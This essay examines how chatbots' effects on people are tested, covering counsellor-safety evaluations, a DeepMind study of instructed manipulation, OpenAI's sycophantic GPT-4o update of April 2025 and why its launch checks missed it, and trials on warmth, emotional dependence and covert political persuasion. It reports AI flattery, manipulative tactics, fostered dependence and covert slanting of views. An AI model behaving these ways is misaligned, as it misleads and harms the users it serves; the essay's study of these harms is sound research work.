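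These figures do not show how often Ruth would encounter violations in daily use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that tend to cause trouble. In the longer conversations, the users were replying to ChatGPT, not the model under test, so the test cannot show how a user and that model would have influenced each other. Huang and colleagues say that a violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

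*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots as counsellors by having a model play clients with 58 psychological profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. It looked for 28 kinds of harmful behaviour by the counsellor, such as encouraging dependence or dismissing a client's distress. If a chatbot behaved well, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. It drew out a clinically significant failure in 91 to 99.7 per cent of cases, depending on the chatbot. A search that keeps trying until it finds a failure will usually find one, so these rates show that the failures are possible but are almost no guide to how common they are. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, also played the client, revised the approach and judged the result, although Lee and colleagues report that human annotators largely agreed with its judgements.

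### Manipulation, measured in people

Both of those tests stop at the chatbot's behaviour. A team at Google DeepMind measured the effect on people as well, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked each participant for a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some participants then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the others read cards that favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal, which was to move the person towards a particular choice. For half of the conversations, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could back their view with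 money, for example by giving up part of their bonus to a campaign. (The campaigns, funds and supplements were invented, as the researchers explained at the end.)

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when not told to. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and more often than the cards did. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

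The result is a problem for any plan to count manipulative behaviour without testing its effect on people. A tester who counted manipulative phrases would have expected one version to be over three times as dangerous as the other. The pattern was different in other areas. On investments, both versions had more influence than the cards, and the manipulative one was better at strengthening a view that the person already leaned towards. On health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. When Akbulut and colleagues ran the policy conversations with simulated users, the model used more manipulative tactics than it did with real people, so a test without people would also have overstated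 the behaviour.

The experiments have limits. Cards cannot answer questions, so some of the chatbot's advantage over them may come from explaining things well, especially on investments. Each participant also had only one conversation, with a chatbot they had no reason to be fond of. But Google included some of the results in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that a company can run a large experiment with people while preparing a release.

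### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic enough for users to notice within a day or two. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech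 Brief* recounts that researchers at Anthropic had already reported in 2023 that systems trained on human preferences often favour a well-written flattering answer over an accurate one.

OpenAI then put its candidates through four kinds of check. They generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests, which could block a launch, were mostly about malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave new versions to a small number of real users and compared their ratings and habits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the version known inside the company as HH was the clear winner, as users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

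The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, because HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. If the employees are right, staff had described the problem clearly and lacked only a measurement of it.

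OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched an update that had good test results even though some of its staff felt uneasy about it.

OpenAI began releasing a new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. It told one user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Few companies have responded to a social harm as quickly as OpenAI did. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it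 began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the version it rolled back to, called GG, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

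In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account that followed, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its most important commitment was to treat problems with personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.

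### What a better test would have measured

An A/B test is a randomised trial on real users, so OpenAI already had a good design for finding out how HH affected people, but it measured the wrong outcomes. Training had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up as a sign of success. The test's other measures had a similar weakness. People return to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that is useful, although an OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

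A simple test could have caught the flattery directly. A tester describes the same weak business plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compares the replies. A sycophantic model is kinder about the user's plan. A few hundred such pairs, scored by people who do not know which version of the model wrote them, would have given the people at the launch meeting a number to consider alongside the A/B results. The tester should repeat the test over ten or twenty turns, with a user who pushes back or gets angrier, because a model may give an honest first answer and then abandon it under pressure.

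Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had such tests, but asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what they would have shown. The history of GG suggests part of the answer. If OpenAI had only compared HH with GG, the version it was replacing, it would have learned how much worse HH was but assumed that GG was acceptable. The company also needed a fixed standard that any version could fail, such as a maximum gap between the verdicts on the two plans.

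None of this would have measured an effect on users. To measure one, OpenAI could have asked people in the A/B test to bring a real decision to the chatbot, then checked whether they could name the main weakness in their plan. It would have needed to ask them again some weeks later, because people tend to overrate warm chatbots at first.

Even a good test on a small number of users will miss rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, in an A/B test that gives each version to 10,000 people, about seven of those using the old version would show such signs. If the new version doubled the number to 14, the company could easily attribute the difference to chance. With 100,000 people on each version, the numbers would be 70 and 140, and the difference would be hard to dismiss. But a test that large exposes many more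 people to a version that may be harmful, so it makes sense only after tests that put fewer people at risk have found nothing.

### Weighing a vague warning against good numbers

OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, and that odd models are common in AI development. Testers can talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. A company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything, and a small group of insiders may not share its users' tastes.

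A good test result should count against a warning only if that result would have been less likely had the warning been right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about six of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound updates. When testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is sycophantic rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent (6 in 24). Suppose also that 60 per cent of sound updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 80 per cent of sycophantic ones, because people like flattery. If the update that made testers uneasy does well in the A/B test, the chance that it is sycophantic rises further, to 31 per cent. If the test instead measured something that flattery damages, so that only 20 per cent of sycophantic updates passed but still 60 per cent of sound ones, a good result would lower the chance from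 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

Whether 31 per cent is too high depends on how much harm a delay does. Holding back HH for a week would have postponed some improvements in science and coding, while releasing it exposed hundreds of millions of people to a model that, by OpenAI's own account, sometimes encouraged impulsive acts. Given that difference, the people at the launch meeting had enough reason to wait if they thought the testers might be right and a few more days could show whether they were.

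The company can use those days to ask the testers which replies bothered them and why, so that a vague complaint like "it feels off" becomes a specific one like "it praises bad plans" or "it won't let me end the conversation". It then writes prompts to provoke that behaviour and has raters compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If the raters see no difference, the company can launch the update with fewer doubts. The decision is harder if nobody can turn the unease into something testable. In that case, releasing the update to a small group of volunteers is a reasonable compromise because the company can still withdraw it easily.

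Recording the testers' opinions before anyone sees the A/B results also helps, because it is hard to keep objecting to a model that users seem to love. After about a dozen updates, the company could compare those notes with what happened after each release. If the testers' unease preceded problems no more often than chance would predict, the company could stop delaying launches because of it.

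## Experiments that assign people different chatbots

Most checks before a release take minutes or days, so they cannot show how a chatbot affects someone who uses it every evening for a month, but a randomised trial that lasts for weeks can. If every participant gets a chatbot and the versions differ in only one design choice, the trial also isolates the effect of that choice.

Suppose Ruth, who has just moved, joins such a trial and gets a warm chatbot, while someone else who has just moved gets a plainer one. After four weeks, average loneliness has fallen from 42 to 40 out of 100 in the warm group and from 42 to 37 in the plain group. People who have just moved often make friends in their first months anyway, so the fall in Ruth's group doesn't show that the warm chatbot helped. The researcher subtracts one group's change from the other's and finds that the warm version left people three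 points lonelier than the plain one did.

The subtraction works only if the researcher keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. If Ruth gets bored and stops after a week, she still counts as a member of the warm group (statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis). Leaving her out would unbalance the groups, because people who stop differ from people who carry on. Sorting participants by anything else they do after the experiment starts causes the same problem, and the best-known finding about chatbots and loneliness relies on this kind of sorting.

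### The MIT and OpenAI trial

That finding comes from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 people who finished it exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three types of conversation (a personal topic each day, a non-personal topic each day or whatever they liked). According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper from the same trial, everyone had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

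Three modes and three types of conversation make nine combinations. Testing all nine lets researchers compare everyone who typed with everyone who spoke, whatever the topic, and use the same people to compare topics across all modes. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person struggles to control.

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots had some advantages over text chatbots, but that these advantages shrank among heavy users. They later withdrew the claim that the version people were assigned made a difference. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports in its abstract that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

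The March text already contained a reason for doubt. It reported two analyses, and the one that allowed for repeated answers from the same person found no significant differences between the versions. The other found some, but it had 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. Only 981 people finished the trial, and 981 × 5 is 4,905, so the analysis seems to have counted each person about five times. Repeating each person's answers adds no information, but it makes the sample look five times as large and chance differences look more convincing.

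However, a null result from this trial doesn't prove that the mode of conversation makes no difference. With about 327 people in each mode, a comparison of two modes can reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, by the same formula that gave the team at Ruth's company 1,400 people per version for a shift of 0.107 SD. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes smaller differences detectable, but the trial was still small for effects of the size that company would act on.

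Newspapers and later researchers paid more attention to something else. People who used the chatbot more, whichever version they had, ended the month lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and reported more problematic use. But nobody assigned them to use it more. Five minutes was the minimum, and each person decided whether to go on. If Ruth quarrels with her sister in the second week, she may talk to ChatGPT for an hour a night and also feel lonelier by the end of the month. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start doesn't remove this confounder, because the quarrel came later. The regression coefficient for daily use is the slope of a line drawn through people who chose different amounts. It does not tell Ruth what would happen if she cut down. (OpenAI's separate analysis of its real users has the same weakness.)

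To test heavy use itself, researchers would have to assign it, perhaps by limiting half the participants to ten minutes a day and the rest to an hour. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show how having ChatGPT affected people.

### Setting warmth as a dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a larger trial with a sharper contrast between the versions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how much a chatbot's behavior encourages a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and shows interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and businesslike.

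The obvious way to make such versions is to write different instructions for the model, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it chooses each word. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers. A steering vector, v, is a list of numbers that points in such a direction, and researchers add some multiple of it, λ, while the model is working:

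new activations = old activations + λ × v

To find v, they assembled about 16,000 examples that each pair a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable, and the relationship-avoiding ones less probable, than in the unaltered model, while subtracting it did the reverse. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A λ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 makes it very warm and −1 makes it very cold.

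The number λ works like the dose of a drug. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot seemed rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent. Strong steering was also hard to override. When simulated users told the chatbot to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

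The trial's results cannot separate the effects of affection from those of agreement, though. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but people with the warmer versions presumably got more agreement as well as more affection.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population on age, gender and race, talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and the researchers questioned them again about a month later.

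### What four weeks of warmth did

After the first conversation, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. People never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that chose between them on first impressions would have overestimated how much its users would prefer warmth a month later.

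Attachment, by contrast, increased. To measure separation distress, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" every Friday. Over the month, people with a warm version scored about six points higher. Scores rose in every group by almost two points a week, and rose faster at warmer doses. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster at warmer doses too. Kirk and colleagues describe the result using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, since people became sadder to stop talking to the warm chatbots even as they enjoyed them less.

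Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a weekend's break, but on the fourth it meant losing the chatbot for good. Some people may have agreed more strongly that week because of this change in meaning, not because they had grown more attached. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the warm and cold versions, since everyone faced the same ending, but it makes the rise weaker evidence that attachment builds steadily with use.

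Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, a λ of 0.5. So did ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, how much it seemed like a friend, and how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship in future. At a λ of 1, the chatbot seems to have put some people off. If the researchers had compared only an ordinary chatbot with the warmest they could make, they might have concluded that warmth does little. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, and the trend was rising, so commercial chatbots were moving towards the dose with the strongest effects. The models' exact positions are uncertain because a language model scored them from single replies.

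The study found little evidence that warm chatbots quickly damage or improve people's mental health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. On average and over four weeks, these intervals rule out the 0.107 SD of harm that the team at Ruth's company set as its threshold, though that team was measuring dependence. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but that benefit also faded.

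People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. The emotional group did no worse than people who had a single session, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. People were not randomly assigned to a trial, so this explanation is tentative.

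Kirk and colleagues had no group without a chatbot either. In a separate experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for a time also showed no significant change in their emotional state, though their social lives changed.

Most of these findings would not have appeared in a study with one session. Detecting fading appeal or growing attachment requires at least two measurements. A month after a single conversation with a warm chatbot, people were not significantly keener on AI companionship and no more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. After a month of daily conversations, those with warm versions scored about six points higher on interest in AI companionship and five points higher on belief in AI consciousness.

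### One more person in 23

Averages can hide a group of people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed over the month. For each participant, they fitted one line to how much the person liked the chatbot and another to the person's separation distress. Liking fell while distress rose for 23 per cent of participants, a pattern they call "decoupled dependency". In the largest category, with 45 per cent, both rose.

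The odds of falling into the dependency category were 1.28 times as high with a warm version as with a cold one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean the risk was 28 per cent higher. If 21 per cent of the people with a cold version fell into the category, their odds were 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266. The odds with a warm version were then 1.28 × 0.266 = 0.340, which is a risk of 0.340 / 1.340, or about 25.4 per cent. That is 4.4 percentage points higher. The number needed to harm is therefore 1 / 0.044, or about 23 people with a warm version for each extra case. It was 11 for a warm version used for emotional conversations compared with a cold one used for policy.

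Doctors use the same arithmetic for the side effects of drugs, so the result sounds more medical than it is. A clinician who suspects dependence asks whether someone has tried to stop and failed, or has neglected work or friends. Kirk and colleagues considered only whether two trends went up or down, so somebody whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 out of 100 while their enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 fits the category as well as somebody in real distress.

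This number may also overstate the harm from warmth. On average, people came to like the warm versions less and the cold versions more, while distress rose in every group. More of the people with a warm version would therefore have landed in the category even if warmth had added nothing to the rise in their distress. Their liking may have fallen simply because it started higher.

The figure of 23 is also less certain than it looks. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether warmth increases the risk. This is defensible when researchers predict the direction beforehand, but it halves the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if warmth had no effect. Their p-value was 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra risk runs from roughly zero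 to almost nine percentage points, which means the interval for the number needed to harm runs from 11 upwards without limit.

I would treat the figure as a reason to run a larger trial with a proper measure of dependence. Multiplying it by ChatGPT's billion users would be a mistake, because the figure compares two kinds of chatbot among people paid £12 an hour to talk to them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

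A single session would have concealed the effects in Kirk and colleagues' trials, but single-session studies of political persuasion have probably made the danger look larger than it is. In many experiments, people discuss a political question once with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and it often succeeds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Given such results, it might seem that a company could move an electorate by quietly slanting its chatbot for months.

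Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

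Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. On that measure, the covert campaign shifted 1 person in 100, too few to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted 21 in 100.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of its group had never encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. All three groups got the same changes, so the comparison remained fair, but the covert chatbot had more chances to raise the subject than it would have had in ordinary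 use.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat.

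The effect also did not grow over the weekly surveys. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, but the effect on them was no larger. The effect was larger, at 0.099 SD, among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, which would make sense if the effect of each mention wore off quickly. That comparison groups people by what they did during the trial, so it has the same weakness as the finding about heavy users and loneliness.

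The comparison between 1 and 21 points is somewhat unfair to the covert campaign, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect moments after it ended, when the arguments were fresh and people could easily tell what the researchers wanted. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect shrank from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD after three weeks. A similar decline would still leave the open conversation's effect much larger than the covert campaign's.

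People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing customers. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they accept that a company might get better results by training a model to persuade or giving it slanted sources. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

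Their result is also a reason for caution about Kirk and colleagues' trial, which required participants to talk to the chatbot every weekday. In the year before the trial, a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support, but only 4 per cent did so daily. Estimating harm in the population requires both the effect of regular conversations and the share of people who have them.

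### Length, dropout and expectations

A four-week trial covers less than half the time Ruth took to go from tax questions to nightly conversations. A longer trial is more expensive, and more participants drop out, but researchers could learn more from the same budget by varying when people stop. If a different quarter of the participants lost access to the chatbot after four, six, eight and ten weeks, researchers could tell whether sadness at the end depends on how long people have used it or simply on losing it.

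Dropout can hide the harm that a trial is meant to detect. Suppose that 20 of 100 people become dependent on a warm chatbot and 10 of 100 on a plain one, and that half of the dependent people in the warm group quit because the experience upsets them. Among those who finish, the rates are 10 in 90 and 10 in 100, so the difference falls from 10 percentage points to about 1. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 per cent of the people who had at least one conversation, and found no difference in dropout between chatbot versions. They paid participants a bonus for each completed week, which probably helped.

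Participants can tell how warm a chatbot is, so researchers can't conceal the treatment as they would with a placebo in a drug trial. Someone who answers questions about sadness every Friday may also guess what the researchers expect. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a test that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. That figure means little alone, because people are polite to machines, but the odds of saying goodbye were only half as high after a single session, which works out at about 28 per cent.

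### Exposing participants to a possible harm

These trials give some people a product that researchers suspect is bad for them. Medical researchers usually justify this by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, and that the answer will protect many more people than the trial puts at risk. Both arguments apply to warm chatbots, which companies already sell to anyone who wants one. But participants are still at risk. About 800 people in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a warm version, and if the number needed to harm is 23, the trial pushed about 35 of them into the dependency category.

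Ethics processes at both the AI Security Institute and Oxford approved that trial. Participants gave informed consent and had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, though people pressed it only for technical faults. They received educational material each week and a longer explanation at the end, with advice on relationships with AI. In a survey, 93 per cent said they had enjoyed taking part. This suggests that the study caused little distress while it ran, but someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may well enjoy it and would have no reason to press the button. Researchers could also check the separation scores every week and move anyone whose score climbs steeply to a plainer version.

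Full disclosure would spoil an experiment on covert persuasion. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not what the chatbot was arguing for. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. Such secrecy seems an acceptable risk when the chatbot has a mild slant on an economic policy, but it would be much harder to defend in a trial where the chatbot professed love to lonely people.

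The people most at risk are the hardest to study. Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, and note that reports of mental health crises among users suggest vulnerable people fare worse. Excluding people with a history of psychosis protects them from the risks of a trial, but it also prevents researchers from learning whether the product is safe for them. A trial could instead offer these people only versions that reduce a suspected risk, and compare those versions with the chatbot they already use.

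### Models that change before the results arrive

A company that updates its models as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o may replace the version in a trial before anyone has analysed the data. Researchers can partly control how long they take to report results. Velez and colleagues, for example, finished their last survey on 1 October 2026 and had a paper ready by 25 November.

Using a steering vector can also address this problem, because the trial then tests a behaviour that many models share. When a company releases a new model, researchers can give it the same 100 prompts that Kirk and colleagues used, score how relationship-seeking its replies are, and look up how a similar level affected people in the trial. This takes hours instead of months, but it assumes that the same level of relationship-seeking has the same effect in a cleverer model, or one that speaks aloud. Researchers could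 check that assumption every year or so by repeating a small part of the trial, at two or three of these levels, on a model that people are using at the time.

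## Experiments that compare using AI with going without it

In the studies by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, every participant was given a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. Answering that question requires a group that does not use a chatbot, and the researchers have to decide what that group does instead.

Suppose Ruth talks to a chatbot every evening for a month and ends up less lonely than someone who carried on as before. The chatbot may have helped her, but so may putting her day into words, and a comparison group that kept a diary would show how much of the benefit came from that. Comparing her with people who text a stranger every evening would test whether a chatbot is as good as human company. Ruth could end up lonelier than they do even if the chatbot helped her. If she used the chatbot for tax questions,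 the sensible comparison would be with the search engine or textbook she would otherwise use.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia made two of these comparisons in one experiment, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they did not know, chatting with a companion chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. All the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the experiment and again on day 15.

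Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted another student, and by about 2 per cent both among those who texted a chatbot called Sam and among those who kept a diary, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the diary group, the researchers might have credited Sam with the 2 per cent drop.

Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. This fits earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, described by Knowledge at Wharton, in which 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot can evidently provide relief on the day, but in Li and Dunn's experiment, two weeks of chatting did not reduce loneliness more than keeping a diary did.

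Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies cannot explain the result. Li suggests that people also need to give support, and students offered much less of it to Sam than to each other. A simpler possible explanation is that the human partner was a potential new friend on the same campus. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and Dunn thinks a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

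Li and Dunn's team found no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier, but a much larger French trial, which used a different comparison, did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

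People in that control group could keep using AI as they already did, so the trial measured the effect of extra personal conversations rather than the effect of having AI. The trial also had no group that kept a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, but four weeks of writing about one's troubles in a notebook might do the same.

### Two weeks without AI

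People who have never used AI are becoming harder to find, so for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues had existing users stop using it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants in exchange for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for fourteen days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

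The group that gave up AI for one day is the control. Zhao and colleagues took this design from studies of social media such as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). All participants agreed to give up AI for money and had the sites blocked, so the groups differ only in how long they went without AI and how much they earned.

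Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD). In short daily surveys, they reported more social interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over time, but they did not work significantly less.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, 442 people answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. Chance could easily account for the increase from the first estimate, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the first and 0.03 to 0.30 SD for the second.

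The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical help, not for company. Some 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when people get practical help from AI instead of from other people, they also lose the company that comes with it. If Ruth can't ask the chatbot how to treat a client's travel expenses, she has to ask the colleague at the next desk, and the two may end up having lunch together.

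The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 42 per cent of the answers described little or no change. Only 7.7 per cent mentioned turning to people instead of an AI, while 9.2 per cent mentioned free time or fewer distractions. A statistical analysis linked more socialising after one week to less loneliness at the end, but nobody assigned people to socialise, so something else may have caused both. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light ones, which fits poorly with the idea that AI use had displaced conversations with people. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it.

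A future trial could test the mechanism directly by adapting the diary method from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026). In that four-day study, office workers gave up language models and opened an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. If participants also recorded what they did instead, researchers could count how often they asked a person, searched the web or gave up on the question.

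### Other explanations for the drop in loneliness

Participants knew whether they had gone without AI for one day or fourteen. Many people believe that a break from technology is good for them, and someone who expects to feel less lonely may report feeling less lonely. The payments may also have affected participants' moods, because those in the fourteen-day group who complied earned an $80 bonus, while the one-day group earned $5.71.

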